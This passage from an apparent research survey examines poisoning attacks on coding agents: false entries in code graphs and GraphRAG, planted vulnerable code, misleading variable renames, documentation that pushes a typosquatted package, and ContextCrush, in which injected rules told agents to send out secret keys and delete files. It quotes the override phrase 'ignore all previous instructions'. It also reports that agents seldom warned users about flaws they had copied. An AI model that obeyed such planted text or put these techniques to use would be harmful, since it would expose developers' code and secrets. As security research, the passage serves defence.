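These defaults make open write access plausible in a hastily assembled internal tool, but they do not show how common it is. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call the pattern common, though they have direct evidence from only one system. When they checked that system again after the main evaluation, all five preconditions still held and the graph had grown to about 42.3 million nodes. They take this as a sign that the weakness is architectural and could not be patched quickly. Yet they also write that making the connection read-only usually takes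 a single configuration change. The agents' trust in the graph may be architectural, but every connected user could write to it, and that looks more like a setting nobody had changed.

### Getting in without database permission

Software flaws could let someone without write permission write to a graph. Graphiti, a package that agents use to store and search knowledge graphs, had a flaw of this kind until version 0.28.2. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32247* (2026) describes how Graphiti pasted values from a search filter, without validating them, into a query written in Cypher, a graph database query language. This is the same mistake as the SQL injection in the running example. The attacker did not need direct access to the server, because hidden instructions in something an agent read could induce the agent to send the malicious filter. The advisory does not describe anyone planting facts this way,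 but injected Cypher could in principle write to the graph if the connection allowed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32247* (2026), the public record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation as of 13 March 2026.

Read-only mode has had flaws too. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35402* describes a flaw in the mcp-neo4j-cypher server that, before version 0.6.0, let certain stored procedures bypass the read-only setting and potentially write to the database. Its listed severity is only 2.3 out of 10, and exploiting it required some existing privileges. An older flaw, which Neo4j fixed in version 0.4.0 of its Cypher server, let a malicious website trigger tool calls on a visitor's own machine if the visitor stayed on the page long enough. All three flaws have fixes, so they mainly threaten teams that update slowly.

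An attacker who can only post content in public can also feed an agent false data without using a database. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe posting a GitHub issue comment that imitated the structure of the data in which the agent receives comments. The model read part of it as a separate comment by a project maintainer. The researchers used this method to trick Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into running malicious commands. Across six models, the underlying technique succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for structured data.

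The forged comment reaches only agents that read that particular issue, while a false graph entry can turn up in any matching query across a company. For an outsider, posting a comment is much easier than breaking into a database. Writing to the graph makes most sense for someone who already has access and wants the false information to reach many people.

### Evidence since May 2026

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the attack on a code graph, and no real incident has come to light. A replication would be fairly easy, since Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list the minimum parts as a model that can call tools, a Neo4j database and an MCP server to connect them. The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because agents have only recently started using code graphs and few teams would have a way to notice a plausible false answer.

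In the closest independent test, Park and colleagues planted false write-ups for security agents to retrieve. When they withheld the correct write-ups, GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted the false claim in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude did so in all five of its own. This suggests that models from different companies will act on false technical information when nothing contradicts it. The test did not involve a graph, a shared database login or a false property.

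*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) tests hostile writes to a graph that serves as an agent's memory, rather than to a code graph. On a graph of 37,066 nodes built from a question-answering dataset, the writes misdirected 22 of 499 simulated transfers that the agent had previously got right, or about 4%. The agent never read the planted text, which worked by changing which genuine records the memory system selected. A check on each record let all 22 through because the records were authentic. The low rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent would believe a false fact that it does read.

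One of the paper's claims to novelty needs qualifying. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues write that ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has no category for corrupting data that agents query while they work, but its entry *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* comes close. The entry covers content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it, including "false or misleading information" as well as hidden instructions. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the catalogue, dates the entry to the first ATLAS update of 2026, before the paper appeared in May. MITRE's definition gives documents as its example, so it fits a planted file better than a direct edit to a database.

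## Corrupting a graph through the material it is built from

An attacker without database access can still change a graph by editing its source material. The ingestion pipeline saves the resulting entries, so they appear in the database log as routine writes.

The main published tests target GraphRAG and use general text, such as medical guidelines and descriptions of malware. GraphRAG uses a language model to extract a graph of entities and relations from documents. It groups closely linked entities into communities, and the model summarizes each one. For each question, the system retrieves the most relevant entities, relations, summaries and original passages, and a model answers from them.

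### Why ordinary poisoned text does worse against a graph

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for plain retrieval indexes. PoisonedRAG plants passages that repeat the target question and then give a wrong answer. It misled a plain retrieval system on 69.5% to 97.4% of questions, depending on the subject, but GraphRAG on only 57.6% to 68.4%.

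The researchers attribute the drop partly to extraction. The model may leave the false claim out of the graph, and when true and false statements appear together, it tends to record the true one. GraphRAG also ranks relations between well-connected entities higher, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage because an entity that appears only in planted text has few connections.

### One false relation behind many questions

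Liang and colleagues then designed GragPoison to get around these obstacles. The attacker can add text to the source documents but can't see the existing documents or the graph, and has to work from a list of target questions.

The running example is Stuxnet, a computer worm. The questions "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" have different answers, but both answers depend on which technique the worm uses. In the example graph, a relation links Stuxnet to DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program.

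The attacker starts by choosing which relations to falsify. A language model breaks each target question into reasoning steps and predicts which relations each step needs. An algorithm then picks the relation that the most questions depend on, sets those questions aside, and repeats until none are left.

For each chosen relation (u, v), the attacker writes text asserting a competing relation (u, v*), where v* is a different entity of the same type. In the example, the text links Stuxnet to process hollowing, in which malware replaces the contents of a legitimate program's memory. The attacker otherwise keeps the wording close to the original fact, so the false statement resembles the questions about as closely as the true one.

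A system that retrieves both the true and false statements may detect the contradiction. The attacker therefore presents the false one as a later change, for example by claiming that an update made Stuxnet switch from DLL injection to process hollowing after a certain date in March 2024. Stuxnet came to light in 2010, so an update in 2024 is far-fetched, but claims of this kind misled GraphRAG on nearly all the cyber-security questions.

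Finally, the attacker strengthens the false relation by planting text that links supporting entities, five by default, to both Stuxnet and process hollowing. One of these entities is process creation, which the text describes as a way to detect process hollowing. The extra links raise the false relation's rank and make its community more likely to reach the model that writes the answer.

Liang and colleagues tested this on four sets of about 300 questions, most of which required combining two facts. GPT-4o wrote the planted text, in pieces of at most 30 tokens (word fragments), and GraphRAG ran on GPT-4o-mini.

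| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

These rates count any wrong answer as a success, possibly including some that GraphRAG would have given without an attack. But GragPoison still succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions when the attacker had to produce a wrong answer chosen in advance, so lenient scoring explains little of the result. The paper's headline figure of "up to 98%" refers to its best cases, which were 98.2% on the cyber-security questions when the attacker knew the graph and 98.4% on a lightweight version of GraphRAG.

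Much of the effect comes from the story of change. In tests where the attacker knew the graph, leaving out the dates cut the success rate by 18.3 points on average, and leaving out the reason for the change cut it by 11.6. Liang and colleagues suggest that a date after the end of training makes the model rely less on what it learned in training. Adding three supporting links had an even larger effect, raising success by 40% to 60%.

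Adding more genuine text barely weakened the attack. Its success rate on the general-knowledge questions was 92.5% with a quarter of the source documents and 89.2% with all of them. Rewording the questions also made almost no difference. Labeling every passage with how trustworthy its source was cut success on those questions from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers knew which passages they had planted and rated those 3 out of 5 and the rest 5 out of 5, whereas a real team would have to guess which passages deserved the lower rating.

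### A false claim as the latest development

*KEPo* (Knowledge Evolution Poison; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that presents a false answer as an update to the true one. The attacker asks the target system a question, notes its correct answer, and has a language model write a short history of how that answer changed. The history starts with an invented earlier stage, passes through the true answer, and ends with the false one as the current state of knowledge.

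In one example, about diagnosing rectal cancer, the planted text describes early research into PET scans (a form of medical imaging) and says that MRI and colonoscopy have been standard practice. It then cites a 2024 oncology report as favouring PET scans and genetic profiling. Because the text acknowledges the old guidelines, it doesn't flatly contradict what a reader familiar with them knows.

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already seen X:

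C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability the model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. The researchers argue that a false claim stated on its own is surprising given the established facts, while a gradual transition makes each step more predictable and helps connect the claim to the existing graph.

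The argument is plausible, but the derivation assumes the key point, that the transition is more probable than the bare claim. Part of the calculated improvement also comes from averaging over about twice as many tokens. A test without the transitions gives better support. It used LightRAG, a lighter relative of GraphRAG, with questions about works of fiction. When the search looked up individual entities and relations, removing the transitions reduced success from 63.3% to 36.6%.

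Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in attack success between plain retrieval and graphs than Liang and colleagues did. They distinguish local search, which looks up individual entities and relations, from global search, which ranks whole communities by their summaries. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions against plain retrieval, but against GraphRAG it succeeded on only 40.1% with local search and 10.7% with global search. KEPo reached 72.2% with local search and 31.7% with global search. Global search is harder to attack because a small amount of planted text rarely dominates the summary of a whole community.

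Each older kind of attack reportedly fails for a different reason. Swapping words for near-synonyms does not confuse a large language model for long. PoisonedRAG's repeated question contains no complete fact for the graph to store, and its false answer ends up in a small, isolated cluster that ranks poorly. A hidden command such as "ignore all previous instructions" names no entity or relation, so the extraction step adds nothing to the graph.

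That last reason suggests that extraction filters out many planted instructions but lets false facts through. A team could see prompt injection fail against its graph and wrongly conclude that the graph was safe. When Chen and colleagues scanned retrieved text for suspicious commands, KEPo's success rate on the fiction questions fell only from 41.6% to 41.0%, because the planted text contained no commands.

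GragPoison did much worse here than in its original paper, averaging 53.8% with local search and 10.7% with global search. The big drops were on fiction and medical guidelines. On MuSiQue, the only question set both studies used, it still reached 80.2% with local search. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its description and allowed one planted text per target, whereas Liang and colleagues used several for each false relation, so the comparison probably understates what GragPoison can do.

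The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) identifies a general problem, which is that researchers have tested each graph attack on its own system with its own definition of success. It also describes an attack by Wen and colleagues (2025) that needs no new documents. They changed a few words in existing text, which altered the extracted graph enough to produce wrong answers.

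### Parsers and language models as graph builders

Neither GragPoison nor KEPo has been shown to work on code. Whether they would depends first on whether a parser or a language model builds the graph, and developers have tried both. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) compares two graphs of the same software, ThingsBoard, one built by the parser Tree-sitter and the other extracted by a language model.

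A parser adds a "calls" edge from processUserRequest to a sanitiser only if the code contains that call, so a comment claiming that the input is already clean has no effect on the graph. But suppose an attacker adds a function called ValidateAndSanitizeInput that returns its input unchanged, and processUserRequest calls it. The parser correctly records the call, and an agent that sees only the names may decide that the path is safe. A call to a sanitiser on a branch that never runs would mislead the agent in much the same way. Where several functions share a name, a parser that relies on syntax alone might link a call to the wrong one, so an attacker might add a function with the same name in another package that the graph covers. All of these attacks require the team to accept some code from the attacker.

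A language model that extracts facts from comments, issues or documentation can record a claim that no code supports. Suppose an attacker comments on an issue, falsely, that ExecuteDatabaseQuery has used parameterised queries since the last release. The model might extract that as a fact, and the pipeline might attach it to the function's existing node. The graph would then hold roughly the same false value that an insider could have entered in the database, but the attacker would need only an issue tracker account.

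GragPoison's tactic of presenting a false claim as a change suits software unusually well, because release notes and closed issues constantly report that something used to work one way and now works another. A claim that a team fixed a database function in March sounds ordinary, whereas a claim that a worm from 2010 changed its methods in 2024 should make a reader suspicious. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that models were similarly ready to accept a falsified property as a normal fix.

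A single false relation could also do more damage in a codebase than in the tests by Liang and colleagues, where each one affected 2.3 to 3.4 target questions on average. Hundreds of functions might call ExecuteDatabaseQuery, and a false claim that it is safe would be relevant to a security question about any of them.

Other features of code would make the attack harder. The pipeline has to connect the claim to the right node, and if the planted text gives the function's name slightly differently, it may create a stray node that no query reaches. A strict schema might have no field for the claim. If a false comment sits next to the code it describes, the extracting model may well rely on the code, just as GraphRAG's model tended to favor true statements when it received true and false ones together. But an issue or a wiki page usually arrives as a separate passage, with no code beside it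 to contradict the claim.

How much text an attacker must plant also depends on how the agent searches. Much of the text GragPoison plants adds supporting links, because GraphRAG ranks what it retrieves. An exact graph query doesn't rank results, so an attacker could leave those links out. KEPo also requires the attacker to ask the target system for its current answer. An outsider usually can't query a company's internal agent, but for open-source software the attacker can find the answer by reading the code.

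A graph built only by a parser seems much harder to poison from outside than one that takes claims from prose. Many teams will want to include both sources, because parsing code doesn't reveal why a function exists or what the team decided about it. In a mixed graph, the agent needs a way to distinguish entries derived from syntax from those based on a model's interpretation of a comment.

### The unpublished attack on agent memory

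As of early October 2026, Truta does not appear to have published the details of her proof of concept. In her abstract, she writes that the attack ends with an agent acting on "knowledge" the attacker controls, but she does not name the memory system she attacked. Readers will have to wait for her talk to learn how often the attack works and what access the attacker needs.

*ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GragPoison, as a baseline for comparison, to an attacker who can neither add documents nor edit the graph and can only get the agent to save ordinary memories. One memory carries the false relation, and up to three more support it. The adapted attack cannot ensure that the system merges the false relation with existing entries or retrieves it later. An attacker who writes through a memory system has to get past both steps, while one who writes directly to the database can skip them.

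### Sourcegraph, Semgrep, CodeQL and Qodana

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues used public documentation to assess four commercial platforms against their five preconditions for Oracle Poisoning. They did not attack any of the platforms.

| Platform | Possible way in | Preconditions only partly met | Feasibility, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcegraph with its assistant Cody | Upload a symbol index containing false definitions | None | High |
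| Semgrep with Semgrep Assistant | Plant a false "memory" or a bad community rule | Missing provenance; missing integrity checks | Moderate to high |
| CodeQL with Copilot Autofix | Contribute a malicious query pack | Write access; missing provenance; missing integrity checks | Moderate |
| JetBrains Qodana with AI Assistant | Change the configuration in the repository | Write access; missing integrity checks | Low to moderate |

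An attacker with access to the build pipeline that supplies Sourcegraph's symbol index could upload a file with false definitions, which Cody would then retrieve as authoritative context. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call this "structurally identical" to the attack they ran. But it requires a different kind of access, and someone who controls a build pipeline may already be able to alter the software itself. The attack would be more worrying if a credential that could only upload indexes were enough. Signed builds would not necessarily help, because a compromised pipeline could validly sign a false index.

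Semgrep searches code for insecure patterns, and its Assistant helps developers decide which warnings are real. The Assistant can store "memories" that guide later decisions. An attacker might plant a memory that a rule for detecting SQL injection produces false alarms. Even if the scanner then correctly flagged the query behind processUserRequest, the Assistant would dismiss the warning. No entry about the code itself would be false, so comparing the stored facts with the source would not expose the attack. One such memory could also suppress warnings from the same rule across many files.

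The CodeQL case fits the definition of Oracle Poisoning less well, because the attack corrupts the tool that reads the data, and Oracle Poisoning is supposed to leave the tools alone. CodeQL is GitHub's engine for querying code, and a query pack is a set of ready-made queries. A malicious pack would raise false alerts, and Copilot Autofix might respond with a "fix" that introduces a vulnerability. The researchers themselves consider Qodana, a code-quality checker, the weakest match, because the attacker needs write access to the repository.

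Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also rate all four assistants as accepting what their data stores return, but this is untested, and documentation can't establish how a model will behave when it reads a false entry. Write access is easier to check, though vendors can change it at any time. A team using one of these products can find out for itself who can upload an index or save a memory, and whether anyone reviews the result.

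## Poisoning the code and documentation that agents retrieve

An attacker who plants a passage in a retrieval index needs two things to happen. The index has to return the passage for a request that a developer actually makes, and the model has to reproduce the passage's flaw in the code it writes. Gadey and colleagues define success for CodePoisonRAG, their own attack on such an index, in this way. Let p be the planted passage and w the weakness it carries. As before, E is the set of passages that reach the model and y is what it writes. The attack succeeds if p is in E and y contains w, so

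P(success) = P(p ∈ E) × P(y contains w | p ∈ E)

If the index returns the passage for half of the relevant requests, and the model copies the flaw in half of those cases, the attack works a quarter of the time.

### Knowing the request or guessing it

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the first direct study of vulnerable code planted in a knowledge base that a code generator retrieves from. It used 12,053 functions from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in C, C++, Java and Python. Each function has a vulnerable version, a fixed version and a description of what it should do. The study used the descriptions as the developers' requests and the fixed versions as the clean knowledge base.

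In one scenario, the attacker knows the request in advance, perhaps from a project's public requirements or code review discussions, and plants the vulnerable functions that most resemble it. With a single planted function, about 48% of the code generated by Code Llama, an open model for programming, was vulnerable.

In the other scenario, the attacker doesn't know the requests, so they sort vulnerable functions into groups and plant representative examples from each, hoping that developers will ask for something common. When the planted code equalled 20% of the knowledge base, about 36% of Code Llama's output was vulnerable. That was about 2,400 functions, far more than an outsider could plausibly slip in.

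Both percentages count all vulnerable code, whatever caused it, and models often write insecure code without seeing poisoned examples. Gadey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62% of model-generated C programs were vulnerable, with no retrieved examples. So the 48% is an upper limit on the planted function's contribution, which could be much lower.

Lin and colleagues also found that the models' code worked better when they were given three retrieved examples instead of one. With one of the two retrievers, however, the extra examples also led to 6.5% more vulnerabilities when the attacker knew the request.

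### A path check replaced with a trim

The attacker in that study could only choose among flaws that real projects had already published, so the planted function might not suit the developer's task. In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker starts by guessing a task developers often ask for, such as a web endpoint that downloads a log file, and finds a secure function that does it. The attacker then picks a weakness that fits the function. For example, code that opens files can be vulnerable to path traversal, in which a visitor supplies a file name that leads to a private file outside the intended folder.

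In the researchers' Java example, the secure function passes the requested file name through securityCheck, a method that confines it to the log folder. The attacker replaces securityCheck with trim, which only removes spaces from the ends of the name. The function keeps its name and inputs and still returns the right log file, so it matches the same requests as before. But the taint chain is now complete, because a passthrough has replaced the sanitiser.

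The attacker then adds a comment claiming that "All file paths are validated and normalized". The comment's security terms may help the passage match requests for safe code, and the claim may make the model more likely to treat the code as safe. The attacker publishes the function in a public repository or dataset and waits for a team to import it. The attacker never sees the team's index, retriever or model, and plants at most one function per task.

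The researchers made 85 of these functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten kinds of weakness. They mixed them with 12,053 clean entries from ReposVul, so the planted functions made up 0.7% of the store. For all 85 requests, the matching planted function ranked in the top three results. Code Llama 13B then wrote the intended flaw in 79 cases (93%), and Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each did so in 68 (80%).

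They repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that looks up advice about relevant vulnerabilities and adds it to the model's input. CodeGuarder barely affected retrieval, since 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached Code Llama. It had more effect on the models' output, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.71 for Code Llama, 0.60 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.40 for Qwen.

### How much of the damage the planted code caused

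Some of those flaws would have appeared anyway. When Gadey and colleagues replaced each planted function with its secure counterpart, Code Llama still wrote the target weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%). They also tested the planted functions without the false comments. The table gives the number of cases in which Code Llama wrote the target weakness.

| Weakness | Secure counterpart | Planted flaw, no false comment | Planted flaw with false comment | With false comment, against CodeGuarder |
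|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 5/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| SQL injection | 2/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| Code injection | 1/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Server-side request forgery | 4/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 3/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Command injection | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Three weaknesses in C | 1/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 16/20 |
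| All | 25/85 | 77/85 | 79/85 | 60/85 |

The full attack therefore raised the rate by about 64 percentage points. The increase was largest in C, where Code Llama almost never wrote these flaws when given secure examples. For cross-site scripting, in which a page displays a visitor's text without neutralising any code in it, Code Llama already produced the flaw more than half the time.

Removing the false comments made the attack fail in only two more cases out of 85, both in SQL injection. Code Llama seems to have copied the flawed code simply because it was in its context, with or without a comment saying it was safe. However, the attack had already reached the maximum for eight of the ten weaknesses without comments, so the test had little room to show a benefit from them. A false claim of safety might matter more to a model that examines the code, or to one that also receives contrary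 advice from CodeGuarder, but the researchers tested neither case.

They also did not report how often the models wrote the target weaknesses with CodeGuarder and a clean store, so we can't tell how much of the 0.71 is due to the attack.

The secure originals may differ from the planted functions by more than the flaw. On CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity from 0 to 1, Qwen's output scored 0.594 against the planted functions and 0.169 against the secure originals. If the attacker had changed only a single method call, code that resembled one version would resemble the other almost as closely. Part of the 64-point difference could therefore come from the planted functions matching the requests better.

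Those requests favoured the attack because each one described the purpose of a particular planted function. Even after the researchers paraphrased every request, all 85 planted functions still reached the top three and Code Llama wrote the flaw in 78 cases. The attack did much worse on tasks the attacker had not anticipated. Across 50 such tasks, a planted function reached the top three in eight, and the target weakness appeared in six of those. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12 for these tasks, though some of the six might have been flawed without the attack.

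The scoring leaves more room for doubt because the researchers asked another language model, GLM-5.1, to judge whether each answer contained the target weakness, and did not run exploits against the generated code. For Qwen's answers, GLM-5.1 put the attack's success rate at 0.80 without the defence and 0.40 with it. DeepSeek-Coder judged the same answers and put the rates at 1.00 and 0.61. The researchers trust GLM-5.1, the larger model, and use its lower figures. That is reasonable, but a gap of about 20 points between judges is worrying.

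The models that wrote the code were also small, with 9 to 16 billion parameters. They had no tools and ran with their built-in reasoning turned off. A current coding agent can open other files and test its work, so the figures of 0.80 to 0.93 could easily overstate the risk to someone using one.

### Changing a variable name

Code in a store can mislead a model even when it has no flaw and its comments are true. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes names in shared code without changing its behaviour. XOXO is short for Cross-Origin Context Poisoning, because coding assistants combine code from many contributors into one input without marking who wrote which part. The researchers examined seven major assistants, all of which gathered such code automatically. None let developers view, limit or log it.

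Their main example resembles the search page in the running example. A developer working on a Python web application asks GitHub Copilot to complete a search feature. The same file has a setting called USE_RAW_QUERIES, and Copilot writes a query that handles the visitor's text safely. The attacker, who can commit code to the project, renames the setting to RAW_QUERIES. The rename doesn't change what the program does, but Copilot now pastes the visitor's text straight into the SQL command.

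Copilot consistently wrote the vulnerable version over several sessions, even when the setting was in a different file. The researchers told GitHub, and their later tests suggest that this particular attack no longer works.

There is no obvious reason why dropping "USE_" should make a query unsafe, so an attacker has to find such names by trial and error. The researchers' search uses the model's confidence in its own output:

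α = (1/|y|) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₍<ₜ₎)

c is the model's input, y is the code it writes, |y| is the number of tokens in y, and each term is the log of the probability the model gave one token, given everything before it. A value near zero means high confidence. The search tries single renamings, records how much each one lowers α, then combines them, starting with those that lower it most. This works because two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further when combined.

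The researchers gave each of eight models three solved problems as surrounding code, after renaming things inside them. On ordinary programming problems, the attack turned an average of 84% of correct answers into wrong ones. On a security benchmark, it turned an average of 52% of secure answers into code that worked but was vulnerable. That rate was 50% for GPT 4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both well behind current models.

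These are worst-case figures. A typical attack on the security benchmark took between about 2,900 and 5,900 queries to the model, so the success rate measures how often an extensive search can find a harmful set of names, not how often a renaming does harm. The attacker also has to recreate the developer's setup closely enough for the result to carry over. But a search that ignored confidence and tried renamings at random did almost as well on most models. That suggests the models are generally fragile, and that a programmer tidying up names could cause the same failure by accident.

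The renamed code contains nothing false, so checking an index against its source would find no mismatch. A reviewer would also have little reason to object to the commit. The resulting flaws are hard to spot because they are mostly omissions. In one case, renaming a function led GPT 4.1 to leave out a check for line breaks in text used in a web response's headers. The attack still requires commit access, so the foothold objection carries some weight. But a reviewer who would reject an SQL injection flaw would probably accept a new variable name.

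### Documentation that recommends the attacker's package

In the package attack on the code graph, the false version of identity-client did damage only if somebody downloaded it from the address in the graph. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes an attack in which an ordinary install command is enough to fetch the malicious package. The attacker uploads the package to a public registry such as PyPI, which supplies Python packages, and then plants documentation that recommends it.

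One example is a package called matplotlib_safe, named to imitate the popular charting library matplotlib. The attacker adds two pieces of text to genuine documentation. The first is a string of unusual characters that raises the page's similarity to likely requests. The attacker doesn't know the exact requests but can collect many typical ones and optimise the string against them. The second is an innocuous-looking code comment that recommends the package, which a language model rewords until other models follow the recommendation.

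The recommendation has to overcome models' strong preference for well-known packages. When Ye and colleagues asked two models to complete a line importing a machine learning package, DeepSeek-v3 chose scikit-learn in all 100 trials and GPT-4o chose it in 98. Models almost never suggest an obscure package on their own, so an attacker who uploads one has little chance of anybody finding it unless retrieved documentation recommends it.

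The attack succeeded more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. It could still work when planted documents made up 0.01% of the store, or about one document in a store the size of CodePoisonRAG's. The tests covered Python, Rust and JavaScript.

The attack does harm only if the developer installs the malicious package. Ye and colleagues assume a developer who doesn't know the package's official name, runs the suggested code, sees an error about a missing package and installs it without checking. An experienced Python programmer might well be suspicious of the name matplotlib_safe. A coding agent with permission to run commands could run the code and install the package itself, and then the attack would depend on whether the agent, or whoever approves its commands, notices the odd name.

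ImportSnare has features of both planting false facts and prompt injection. A comment that recommends a package implies that the package exists and is suitable, and the package does exist once the attacker uploads it. But the researchers also tuned the wording to steer the model, and they call the added text a jailbreaking sequence. A filter for suspicious instructions might catch some of these comments, though many legitimate documentation pages also recommend packages.

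### ContextCrush

Context7, a documentation service that coding agents were already using, had a related flaw that delivered instructions rather than false facts. The service, run by Upstash, supplies current documentation for software libraries to agents such as Cursor and Claude Code through an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has more than 8 million downloads.

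Context7 let the maintainers of a library add "Custom Rules", which are instructions for AI assistants on using the documentation. Researchers at Noma Labs found that the service passed these rules to agents unchanged. An attacker could register a new library with a GitHub account, write malicious rules for it, and wait for a developer's agent to request its documentation. In the researchers' test, the rules instructed the agent to look for files containing passwords and keys, send their contents to the attacker's repository, and delete local files as a supposed cleanup.

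Noma reported the flaw, which it named ContextCrush, on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work on it the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitises the rules. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) gives 18 August 2026 as the official record's publication date, almost six months after the fix. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and classes the flaw as prompt injection. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates its severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, although the magazine called it critical.

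ContextCrush is relevant to false facts because it let a stranger with a GitHub account put text into the input of other people's coding agents through a service those people trusted. Noma's researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores to make a library look credible. Sanitising the rules should stop commands to delete files, but it probably would not stop a documentation page from falsely stating that a library's query function cleans its input, because documentation normally contains statements like that.

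The download figure overstates the attacker's reach. Agents received the malicious rules only when they asked about the attacker's library, so the attacker still had to get developers interested in it. Taking over the entry for a library that people already used would have been far more dangerous.

### Agents copy insecure code without an attacker

An index of a company's own code almost certainly contains some insecure functions that nobody planted. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy such flaws. They did not study deliberate poisoning, but they note that it would exploit the same mechanism.

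The researchers prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed a piece of code where a known memory-safety flaw could occur, such as reading beyond the end of a buffer, and asked the agent to write the missing part from a short description. The two tasks in each pair differed only in the similar code elsewhere in the project, which was mostly secure in one version and mostly insecure in the other. They then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the flaw. This test is more reliable than asking a language model whether the code is secure, but it detects only that one flaw.

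GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built and passed the test 91% of the time with secure code nearby, but only 42% of the time with insecure code nearby. Across five agents, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest was 25. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so CodePoisonRAG's basic finding does not depend on its small models. Because the agents were reading the project's live files, doing without a stored index would not have protected them.

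Three of the agents, when asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they attributed it to following similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. They seldom mentioned a problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

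Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Telling them to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the XOXO experiments, Štorek and colleagues told their models to follow the style and naming of the surrounding code, which may well have made the models easier to mislead.

A second experiment shows that the measured effect of an attack depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues gave three agents 96 tasks that each required a new web application, written either alone or beside finished applications that it did not depend on. Compared with working alone, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. More than half of the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure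 neighbours therefore came from the benefit of secure examples rather than the harm from insecure ones.

CodePoisonRAG's baseline replaced each flawed function with a secure one, so its 64-point effect probably combines the same two things, the addition of a bad example and the loss of a good one. Pushing a good example out of the top three does damage, so it is fair to count that loss. But the figure would not apply to a team whose index had no good example to lose, because the attack changes very little when the planted function displaces one that is equally insecure. To measure its own exposure, a team would have to run the same requests against its current index, with and without the planted passage, and compare the results.

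Poisoning does give an attacker one advantage over ordinary bad code, the choice of flaw. Sun and colleagues found that agents mostly picked up flaws of the same type as those in the neighbouring code, and that neighbours with unrelated flaws had small and inconsistent effects. An attacker who plants a particular weakness could therefore hope that agents will reproduce it in code whose purpose the attacker has guessed, and would know what to look for in the finished software. Lin and colleagues counted every vulnerability, so their study cannot measure this advantage. CodePoisonRAG comes closer because it counts only the weakness the attacker chose.

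## What makes a planted entry believable

Vulnerable code in a retrieval index can do harm because a model may simply copy it, but a false entry in a code graph usually does harm only if the model treats it as true. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured how often nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did this in the missing-sanitiser attack.

Each model ran 30 times with a single tool for querying the code graph. Its instructions described it as a security analysis agent and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. The user asked whether SQL injection was mitigated in processUserRequest and told the model to check the call chain in the graph. The tool returned the three planted functions, with notes describing the sanitiser as compliant with OWASP guidance. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. Every model therefore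 had a 100% trust rate (the share of trials in which it accepts a planted claim).

The researchers repeated the trial with the false package version and got the same result in all 270 runs, 30 for each of nine models. Any one model's true acceptance rate could still be as low as 88%, but the same result across all nine leaves little doubt that the models normally accepted the false information.

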